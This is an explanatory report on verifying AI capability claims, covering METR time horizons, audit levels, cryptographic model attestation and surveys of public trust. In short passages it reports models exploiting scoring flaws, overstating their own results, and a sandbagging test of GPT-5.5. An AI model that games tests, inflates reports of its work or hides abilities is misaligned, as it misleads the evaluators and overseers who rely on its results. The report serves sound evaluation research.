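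Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't mean that models are overcoming equal amounts of difficulty each year.

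Some apparent successes also turn out to be cheating. The first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring in some of its successful runs, which automatic scoring alone would have counted. When those runs no longer counted as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The horizon may not apply to other kinds of work, because most of the tasks have answers that a program can check, and developers train models heavily on exactly such tasks. Kinniment and colleagues therefore included work that calls for judgement in the November update. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The models also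 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and wasn't surprised by the results. "A work week" fairly describes what Astra can do on well-specified software tasks, but not what it can do in an average week at a research laboratory.

### Epoch AI's test of original research

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested how well AI models could invent a new way to train AI, one of the hardest parts of AI research. It compared their methods with one that people had devised. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, Sol's would have raised it to 51.5 and Fable's to 50.2.

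In their write-ups, both models overstated what they had achieved. An evaluator who graded the write-ups, as a busy reviewer might, would have given the models too much credit. Evaluators can guard against this by measuring the invented method itself. The problem matters more as companies use AI to run and report their own experiments, because a model's inflated account of its work could become a public capability claim without anyone intending to exaggerate.

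The test covers a single invention, so it provides little evidence about how often models could make smaller improvements. The result also doesn't contradict METR's finding at Anthropic, because AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments even if people still supply most of the new ideas.

### Standards for evaluators

In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which kind of claim each report supports. To show what a model can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare models, they should fix the conditions in advance. To test safeguards, they should match the resources of a real attacker. They should also explain how they looked for cheating, leaked questions, refusals and broken tasks. This advice is sound and would have prevented much of the confusion over Astra's two scores. OpenAI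 also has an interest in the advice, since it asks evaluators to run at least one test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent.

A proposal for full audits comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of what evaluators were doing in January 2026. They rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system.
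- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's statements for granted.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had materially deceived them.

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. METR's work inside Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, because METR examines the whole company and can compare public statements with private ones. Transluce's pilot, which covers a few models and selected tests, is nearer to AAL-1.

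The paper also proposes that audit findings expire. A company may change its model or software within days of an audit, so each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them fails. The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms. Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper. Their organizations would gain work from such a system, but would also face stricter rules about money and conflicts of interest.

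Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her objection applies less to capability claims, since an evaluator today can confirm or refute "This model scored 91% on these questions with this harness" but not "This model is safe to deploy."

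### Proving which model ran

Cryptography can reduce how much evaluators have to trust a company about which model answered their questions. The company first publishes a hash of the weights, a kind of fingerprint that could also have settled part of the dispute over Reflection 70B. It must then prove, without revealing the weights, that the model with that hash produced the answers.

One way is to use a chip with a sealed area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read:

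1. The company loads the encrypted weights and the test program into the sealed area. The chip computes a hash of each.
2. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The evaluator checks the signature and so learns which model and program are running.
3. The evaluator encrypts the questions so that only the program in the sealed area can read them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only a signed score.

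The evaluator tests the model without seeing its weights or showing the company the questions. But the evaluator must be able to inspect the test program, because it could contain a hidden instruction to copy out the questions. If the company later runs its public service in the same way, customers can compare hashes to check whether they are getting the tested model. That would have answered the main question about o3 in April 2025, which was whether the released model was the one that had been tested.

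Chips with this feature are already on sale, including Nvidia's data-centre processors. However, researchers with physical access to the machine have extracted keys from several such designs, and in an AI evaluation the company being tested often owns the machine or rents it from a partner. The method therefore makes deception much harder but not impossible.

The other way relies on mathematics instead of hardware. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and checking a multiplication is much cheaper than doing it. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C for matrices with n rows and n columns. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and tests whether

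A(Br) = Cr

If C is wrong, it passes each test with a probability of at most one half, so the chance that it passes all 20 is at most one in a million. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, multiplying A and B by the ordinary method takes 10¹² multiplications of single numbers, while all 20 tests together take about 6 × 10⁹, about 170 times fewer.

This simple checker needs access to the matrices. A zero-knowledge proof uses related ideas to show that a calculation is right while keeping some of its inputs secret, in this case the weights. The company still sees the questions because it has to run the model on them. Hiding the questions too would require calculating on encrypted data, which is far slower still.

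Researchers have produced zero-knowledge proofs for smaller language models, but making the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. An evaluator could save money by spot-checking. The company would first commit to all its answers, and the evaluator would then demand proofs for a random k of them. If the company had used a different model for a fraction f of the answers, the chance of catching it would be about

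1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 10% and k = 30, that is 96%. Even so, the sealed chip is much closer to practical use for the largest models. Neither method would show that the questions were good, or that the company hadn't trained on similar ones. Evaluators inside a company can get some of the same assurance more easily by looking up which model version answered their questions.

### Objections to outside testing

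In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

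Gyges wrote this in September 2026. In November METR published a less flattering account of Anthropic's August report than Anthropic's own, and disclosed how much evidence the company had redacted. This suggests that METR's judgement is more independent than Gyges feared. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement, so this doesn't answer the point about power. Brundage and colleagues suggest several partial remedies, including standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also get Transluce's unredacted findings.

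Evaluators have also complained about short testing time. METR had relatively little time with o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. When the UK institute raised the token budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the end. A rushed test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and its failure to find an ability is weak evidence that the ability is missing. METR and Apollo now get months inside companies, which is a reasonable response, but a longer stay doesn't help with a model that arrives a few days before launch.

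The third objection is that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo looked for this in GPT-5.5 by leading the model to believe that high scores might cause its developers to remove the ability or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. Without the reasoning records, Apollo could have reported the high scores but not the model's suspicion.

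Sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability during a test, is a much smaller problem for claims that a model can do something than for claims that it can't. It makes a model look weaker than it is, so a high score in an outside test still counts. But a low score is weak support for a claim such as "this model can't help anyone build a biological weapon", because the model may be sandbagging. Reading the model's reasoning helps there, but only if the model writes down what actually drives its answers, and one referee of the DeepSeek-R1 paper gave good reasons to doubt this.

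## Which practices changed expert and public trust

The table lists the main cases, with answers to the six questions that apply to any capability claim. The last column gives the effect on trust where somebody recorded one.

| Case | Who chose the task? | Unseen? | Who ran the test? | Who graded it? | Attempts and cost disclosed? | Can others repeat it? | Effect on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
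| AlphaFold 2 at CASP, 2020 | CASP | Yes | DeepMind | Assessors, blind | No | Since 2021 | Assessors who suspected cheating accepted the score |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | DeepMind | By its own account | DeepMind | DeepMind | In part | After six months, for academics | Over 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter |
| OpenAI at the IMO, 2025 | IMO | Yes | OpenAI | Medallists, not the IMO | No | No | A rival disputed the medal, but critics accepted the proofs |
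| DeepMind at the IMO, 2025 | IMO | Yes | DeepMind | IMO coordinators | In part | No | Critics accepted the proofs, as they did OpenAI's |
| First Proof, June 2026 | Mathematicians | Yes | First Proof | Referees, blind | Yes | Yes | Headlines said humans had won |
| o3 on FrontierMath, 2024 | Epoch AI, paid by OpenAI | OpenAI held most answers | OpenAI | Program | No | Not that version | Epoch AI's lead mathematician wouldn't vouch for the score |
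| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | ARC Prize | Yes | ARC Prize | Program | Yes | Not that version | Unclear |
| Llama 4 on the Arena, 2025 | Voters | Yes | Arena | Voters, blind | No | Public version did worse | Arena tightened its rules |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | ARC Prize | Yes | ARC Prize | Program | Yes | On the public games | Chollet moved his AGI forecast closer |
| Reflection 70B, 2024 | HyperWrite | No | HyperWrite | Program | No | Yes, and the rerun failed | Doubts within about a day, which corrected scores didn't remove |
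| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | DeepSeek | No | DeepSeek | Program | In part | Yes | A referee cited outside replications in its favour |
| OpenAI's proofs, October 2026 | OpenAI | Open problems | OpenAI | Lean, for under half | Total attempts only | The proofs, not the search | Many mathematicians accepted the results but criticised the company |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Alpöge | Open problem | Alpöge, with Claude | Lean and other checkers | Not in full | The check, not the search | "Full confidence" from the Lean and Mathlib communities |
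| GPT-4.5's Turing test, 2025 | Researchers | New conversations | Researchers | Interrogators, blind | Yes | With the same model version | Unclear |
| Forecasting bots, 2026 | Metaculus | Future events | Bot makers | Events | In part | No | De Neufville went from "can't compete" to "close" |
| METR inside Anthropic, 2026 | METR | Not applicable | METR | METR | Much evidence redacted | No | A well-known podcaster cited it for a much shorter forecast |

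### What would count as evidence

Showing that a check changed someone's trust requires evidence of their doubts beforehand, evidence of their view afterwards, and a statement that the check was the reason. Otherwise, a lifelong enthusiast who praises a careful test could be mistaken for someone the test persuaded.

By that standard, the best case is still CASP in 2020, where the assessors suspected cheating until they ran a further test of their own. They knew DeepMind only by a number when they voiced the suspicion, so its reputation hadn't made them more trusting.

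Someone may believe one result, trust the company that announced it, or think that AI in general is advancing fast, and a check can change one of these beliefs without changing the others. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release with the line "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." That complaint would apply even if every proof were correct. Aaronson rejects it, comparing it to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted his strange new identities. But he also wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to behave better, so believing the results hasn't made him less wary of the companies.

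### Experts who changed their minds

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many AI researchers, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

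Mathematics was a major reason. In Patel's telling, AI went from struggling with school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in 2026. He also cites three pieces of evidence that AI is speeding up AI research:

- METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.
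- OpenAI reported that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.
- Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

Outsiders had checked some of this. Lean had certified the Navier–Stokes result, and METR had spent about three months inside Anthropic. But the other two items are the companies' own figures, and Patel lists them beside METR's without treating them as less reliable. His summary of METR's finding also leaves out its wide margin of error and Anthropic's redactions. An outside check helped to change his mind, but it's hard to say how much.

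Patel thinks mathematics is a preview of AI research because both contain many well-defined problems whose answers researchers can check. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training recipe gives a better model, and care much less about the theory behind it. Checkable answers therefore seem to matter to his forecast mainly as a sign of where AI will improve next, and secondarily as a reason to believe an announcement.

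Scott Aaronson's own change was more gradual, and his account doesn't single out any one test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said they'd start to worry about an AI takeover once AI solved major mathematical problems or its agents broke out of containment. He thinks those signs have now appeared. He dates the first of them to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program of a decade ago, and thinks they accelerated in the summer and autumn of 2026.

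Robert de Neufville and François Chollet also changed their views after outsiders ran tests, but neither case clearly shows that outside testing was the reason. De Neufville had begun working with an AI forecasting company in the meantime. Chollet was reacting to results from his own foundation, which he had little reason to doubt, and the speed of progress surprised him.

Some mathematicians changed their minds before anyone had checked the October claims. Proofs and Prompts collected reactions to the release, including one from Xiaolei Wu, who woke up to messages containing a list of solved problems and saw almost all the major open ones in group theory on it. Wu had expected such a day to come about a year later. OpenAI had published Lean proofs for all ten of its August results, which may have made the October claims easier to believe immediately. If so, checking one set of results also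 makes the company's next announcement more credible. This is a guess, because Wu doesn't mention the August proofs as a reason.

Essays like Patel's are a biased sample, because people rarely write long essays to say their views haven't changed. Forecasts from the same group of researchers shortly before and after a verified result would be much better evidence.

### Experts who accept the results and still doubt

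Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who agrees that AI is starting to automate mathematical proof but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. More Lean proofs wouldn't resolve his doubt about AI's ability to ask questions, since Lean checks answers. The October results went well beyond hunting for counterexamples, which Leech and colleagues count as only 78 of the 372, but they don't resolve it either, because people had posed all the problems.

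Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without having the ability Ord asks for. They agree about what the systems have done but disagree about how far it carries over to other work. Stricter verification of scores can't settle that disagreement, because even a verified score doesn't establish the broader ability.

Forecasts of AI progress show a similar pattern. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in late November. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He isn't sceptical about what the next models will do, since he expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both men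 knew of the same proofs and test scores, so their disagreement must come mostly from elsewhere. (A median of 2040 doesn't show that the year's results left Erdil unmoved, because his median may have been later before them.)

Aaronson has less patience with people, none of whom he names, who say "wake me up when AI does X" and pick a new X each time AI does the old one. A doubter could avoid this criticism by writing down in advance, as in pre-registration, which result would change their mind and under what conditions. The conditions matter because switching to a harder test can be justified. For example, someone who had promised to be impressed by a near-perfect score on one ARC-AGI-3 game would have had good reason to reconsider Opus 4.6's score after learning that people had built the harness for that game.

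### What the public says about companies and testing

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, found that 45% had no trust at all in those leaders, 29% had "not so much" trust, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. It also found that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

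People also prefer outside testers to the companies. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall asked a nationally representative sample in 2025 who should test the safety of AI systems before release. Of the respondents, who could evidently choose more than one answer, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. Brundage and colleagues cite such polling as a sign that the public wants audits.

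The wording of the question affects how firm such support looks. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 89% favoured making companies publish their safety-test results (margin of error 2.8 points). The answers to the question on publishing results ran from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" and add up to 100%, so people without a view apparently had to pick a side. When respondents were asked whom they trusted more to judge whether a particular model was safe, they could say they didn't know enough, and 56% did. Another 30% chose the US government, and 14% chose Anthropic, the model's developer.

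All these questions are about safety. The answers show that people want independent testing, but they don't show that a good result would make people believe a company's claim that its model can do something new.

Belief in AI's abilities and trust in the companies that use it can move separately. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of people who thought AI did worse than humans had fallen since 2023 by seven points for driving, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. The share who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly had been rising, but fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Over the same year, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. A company that proves its model is better at something may therefore convince people without gaining their goodwill. People who fear losing their jobs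 to AI could find a verified result more worrying than a doubtful one.

### Experiments with certificates and proofs

Experiments can show how a check affects trust, which surveys can't. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports a pre-registered online study of 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to entrust to an investment adviser.

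The researchers assigned them at random to one of four advisers. One was an AI with no information about its quality. Another was the same AI with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars. The third came with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, and the fourth was a certified human. Results for the three AI advisers:

| | No information | Certified | Proven |
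| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

Only the differences in the last row were statistically significant. The information about quality explained 0.3% of the variation in trust (η² = 0.003). The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.34 to +0.10 points for the proof's effect on trust, so the proof can't have raised trust by much. The median investment was €65,000 with the proven adviser and €50,000 with the other two AIs, which led the researchers to wonder whether a proof affects behaviour more than it affects stated trust. It may, but their tests found no reliable difference in investment.

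Then the researchers told half the participants that the adviser had earned 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust in the two groups now differed by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect. The text attributed the returns partly to market conditions, so participants gave more weight to an outcome that depended partly on luck than to a proof that covered every possible customer.

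The certificate and the proof may increase trust more outside this study. Participants had no real money at stake, and few people know what a formal proof of software is. The descriptions were also franker than most advertising, since participants with the certified AI read that the certificate did not ensure that the AI worked correctly.

Tausch and colleagues review earlier research on labels, which gave mixed results. A 2024 experiment found that AI certification labels had no effect on trust, while a 2016 study found that seals on shopping websites raised it. One proposed explanation is that labels raise trust when it starts low but not once it passes a certain point. If so, an outside check could do more for a distrusted AI company than it did for an imaginary bank, but Tausch and colleagues did not test this.

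People also respond to certificates less strongly than they say they value them. In one survey, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing one. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, preferred labels from an unbiased third party. Neither finding shows that a certificate or label would have changed anyone's decision.

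People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a label. A 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal certifying online shops' business and security practices, found that shoppers took it as a sign of better products. People could misread the IMO's certificate in the same way, because it covered DeepMind's marks but not how the model earned them.

None of these studies tested a capability announcement. Researchers could test one by showing people different versions of the same announcement, with a self-reported score, a passed outside check or a failed one, and then asking separately how much they trust the result, the company and AI in general. Detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, would take about 400 people per version.

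### Other reasons trust might change

People who use AI a lot are more optimistic about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July. Among heavy users, 29% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 14% of light users and 9% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But the survey can't show whether using AI makes people optimistic or whether optimists use it more.

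Even if use alone explained why heavy users are more optimistic than non-users, the growth in use wouldn't shift national opinion much. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72%. If optimism among those additional 22% of adults rose by 20 points, from the level of non-users to that of heavy users, the national share of optimists would rise by 0.22 × 20, or 4.4 points, only slightly more than the Annenberg survey's margin of error of 3.5 points.

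Direct experience with AI isn't a reliable guide to its abilities either. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Experience can also make people too skeptical. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and has seen nothing like the progress Patel described. The reader may be right about that job, but office work with a public model is weak evidence about AI research with an unreleased one.

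The Annenberg survey also allows a before-and-after comparison for a particular check, because 1,241 of its respondents had answered the same questions in February and March. First Proof published its blind-refereed results on 10 June, between the two rounds, though most respondents had probably never heard of it. The share of respondents who expected AI to harm the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose by about 12 points over the same months, so the survey could detect a real change of opinion.

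Opinion seems to move faster with general news. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favourable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% in a month, and unfavourable ones fell from 51% to 45%, while people were hearing both good and bad news. The survey ended on 5 October, the day before OpenAI released its results on 372 problems, so those proofs can't have caused the change. Some of the change may be sampling error. Reputation and repetition could also matter, but none of these surveys measured either.

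### Journalists and scientists as go-betweens

Hardly anyone outside the field reads referee reports or compiles Lean files. A survey of US adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, found that people mainly learn about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that only 15% always check AI's answers against another source, which is far easier than checking a company's benchmark. It also found that people trust independent scientists and distrust chief executives.

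Verification probably changes public opinion, if at all, through the few people who look at the evidence and the larger number who write about it. Either group can lose the details. First Proof's referees carefully graded ten problems in June, and Gulf News summarized the result as "humans won". TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's score in one harness with an older model's score in another. Patel gave his audience METR's estimate without its error range. Careful writers can still use a good check to correct the record, as TNW did, but many readers will have seen only the first version.

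Go-betweens also need to be credible. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that audits can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences. The public can't easily judge whether either condition is met. Someone who doesn't know what METR is has no reason to prefer its estimate to Anthropic's, and would have to rely on a journalist to explain the difference.

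### Whether a failure counts for more than a pass

People often assume that a failed check does more damage than a passed one does good. Bayes' rule implies that this depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Take the invented outside test from the beginning, which a capable system passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 3% of the time:

| Belief before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
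| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 77% | 1% |
| 50% | 97% | 9% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 48% |

A test result changes people's beliefs more when they didn't expect it. People who trust a company expect it to pass, so a failure affects their beliefs more than a pass does, and the reverse is true of people who distrust it. A company whose audience already distrusts it should therefore have more to gain than to lose from a sound outside test, at least in how much people believe that one result.

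A failed reproduction is also evidence about the company. When Artificial Analysis couldn't reproduce Reflection 70B's scores, readers had reason to doubt HyperWrite's care or honesty, and therefore its other claims. The corrected scores a month later were within three points of the announced ones on four of the six benchmarks, but many people still weren't convinced. A successful reproduction raises trust less than a failed one lowers it, since people expect a company to report its scores correctly.

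The robo-adviser experiment found a similar asymmetry. Before the news, participants rated their advisers' dependability at 4.50 out of 7 on average. The rating was 4.91 among those who then heard about the gain and 3.42 among those who heard about the loss. The loss lowered the rating by more than two and a half times as much as the gain raised it, even though the gain was larger. This is only indirect evidence, because participants were reacting to a product's failure rather than to a check.

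Mistakes by the checker also damage trust. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on AI-generated images, found that people's trust in the labels was fragile if some of them were wrong. Epoch AI risked a similar loss of trust when it announced that 42% of FrontierMath's problems had needed correction or removal. An evaluator that finds an error in its own test has a reason to keep quiet about it unless readers give it credit for disclosing the error.
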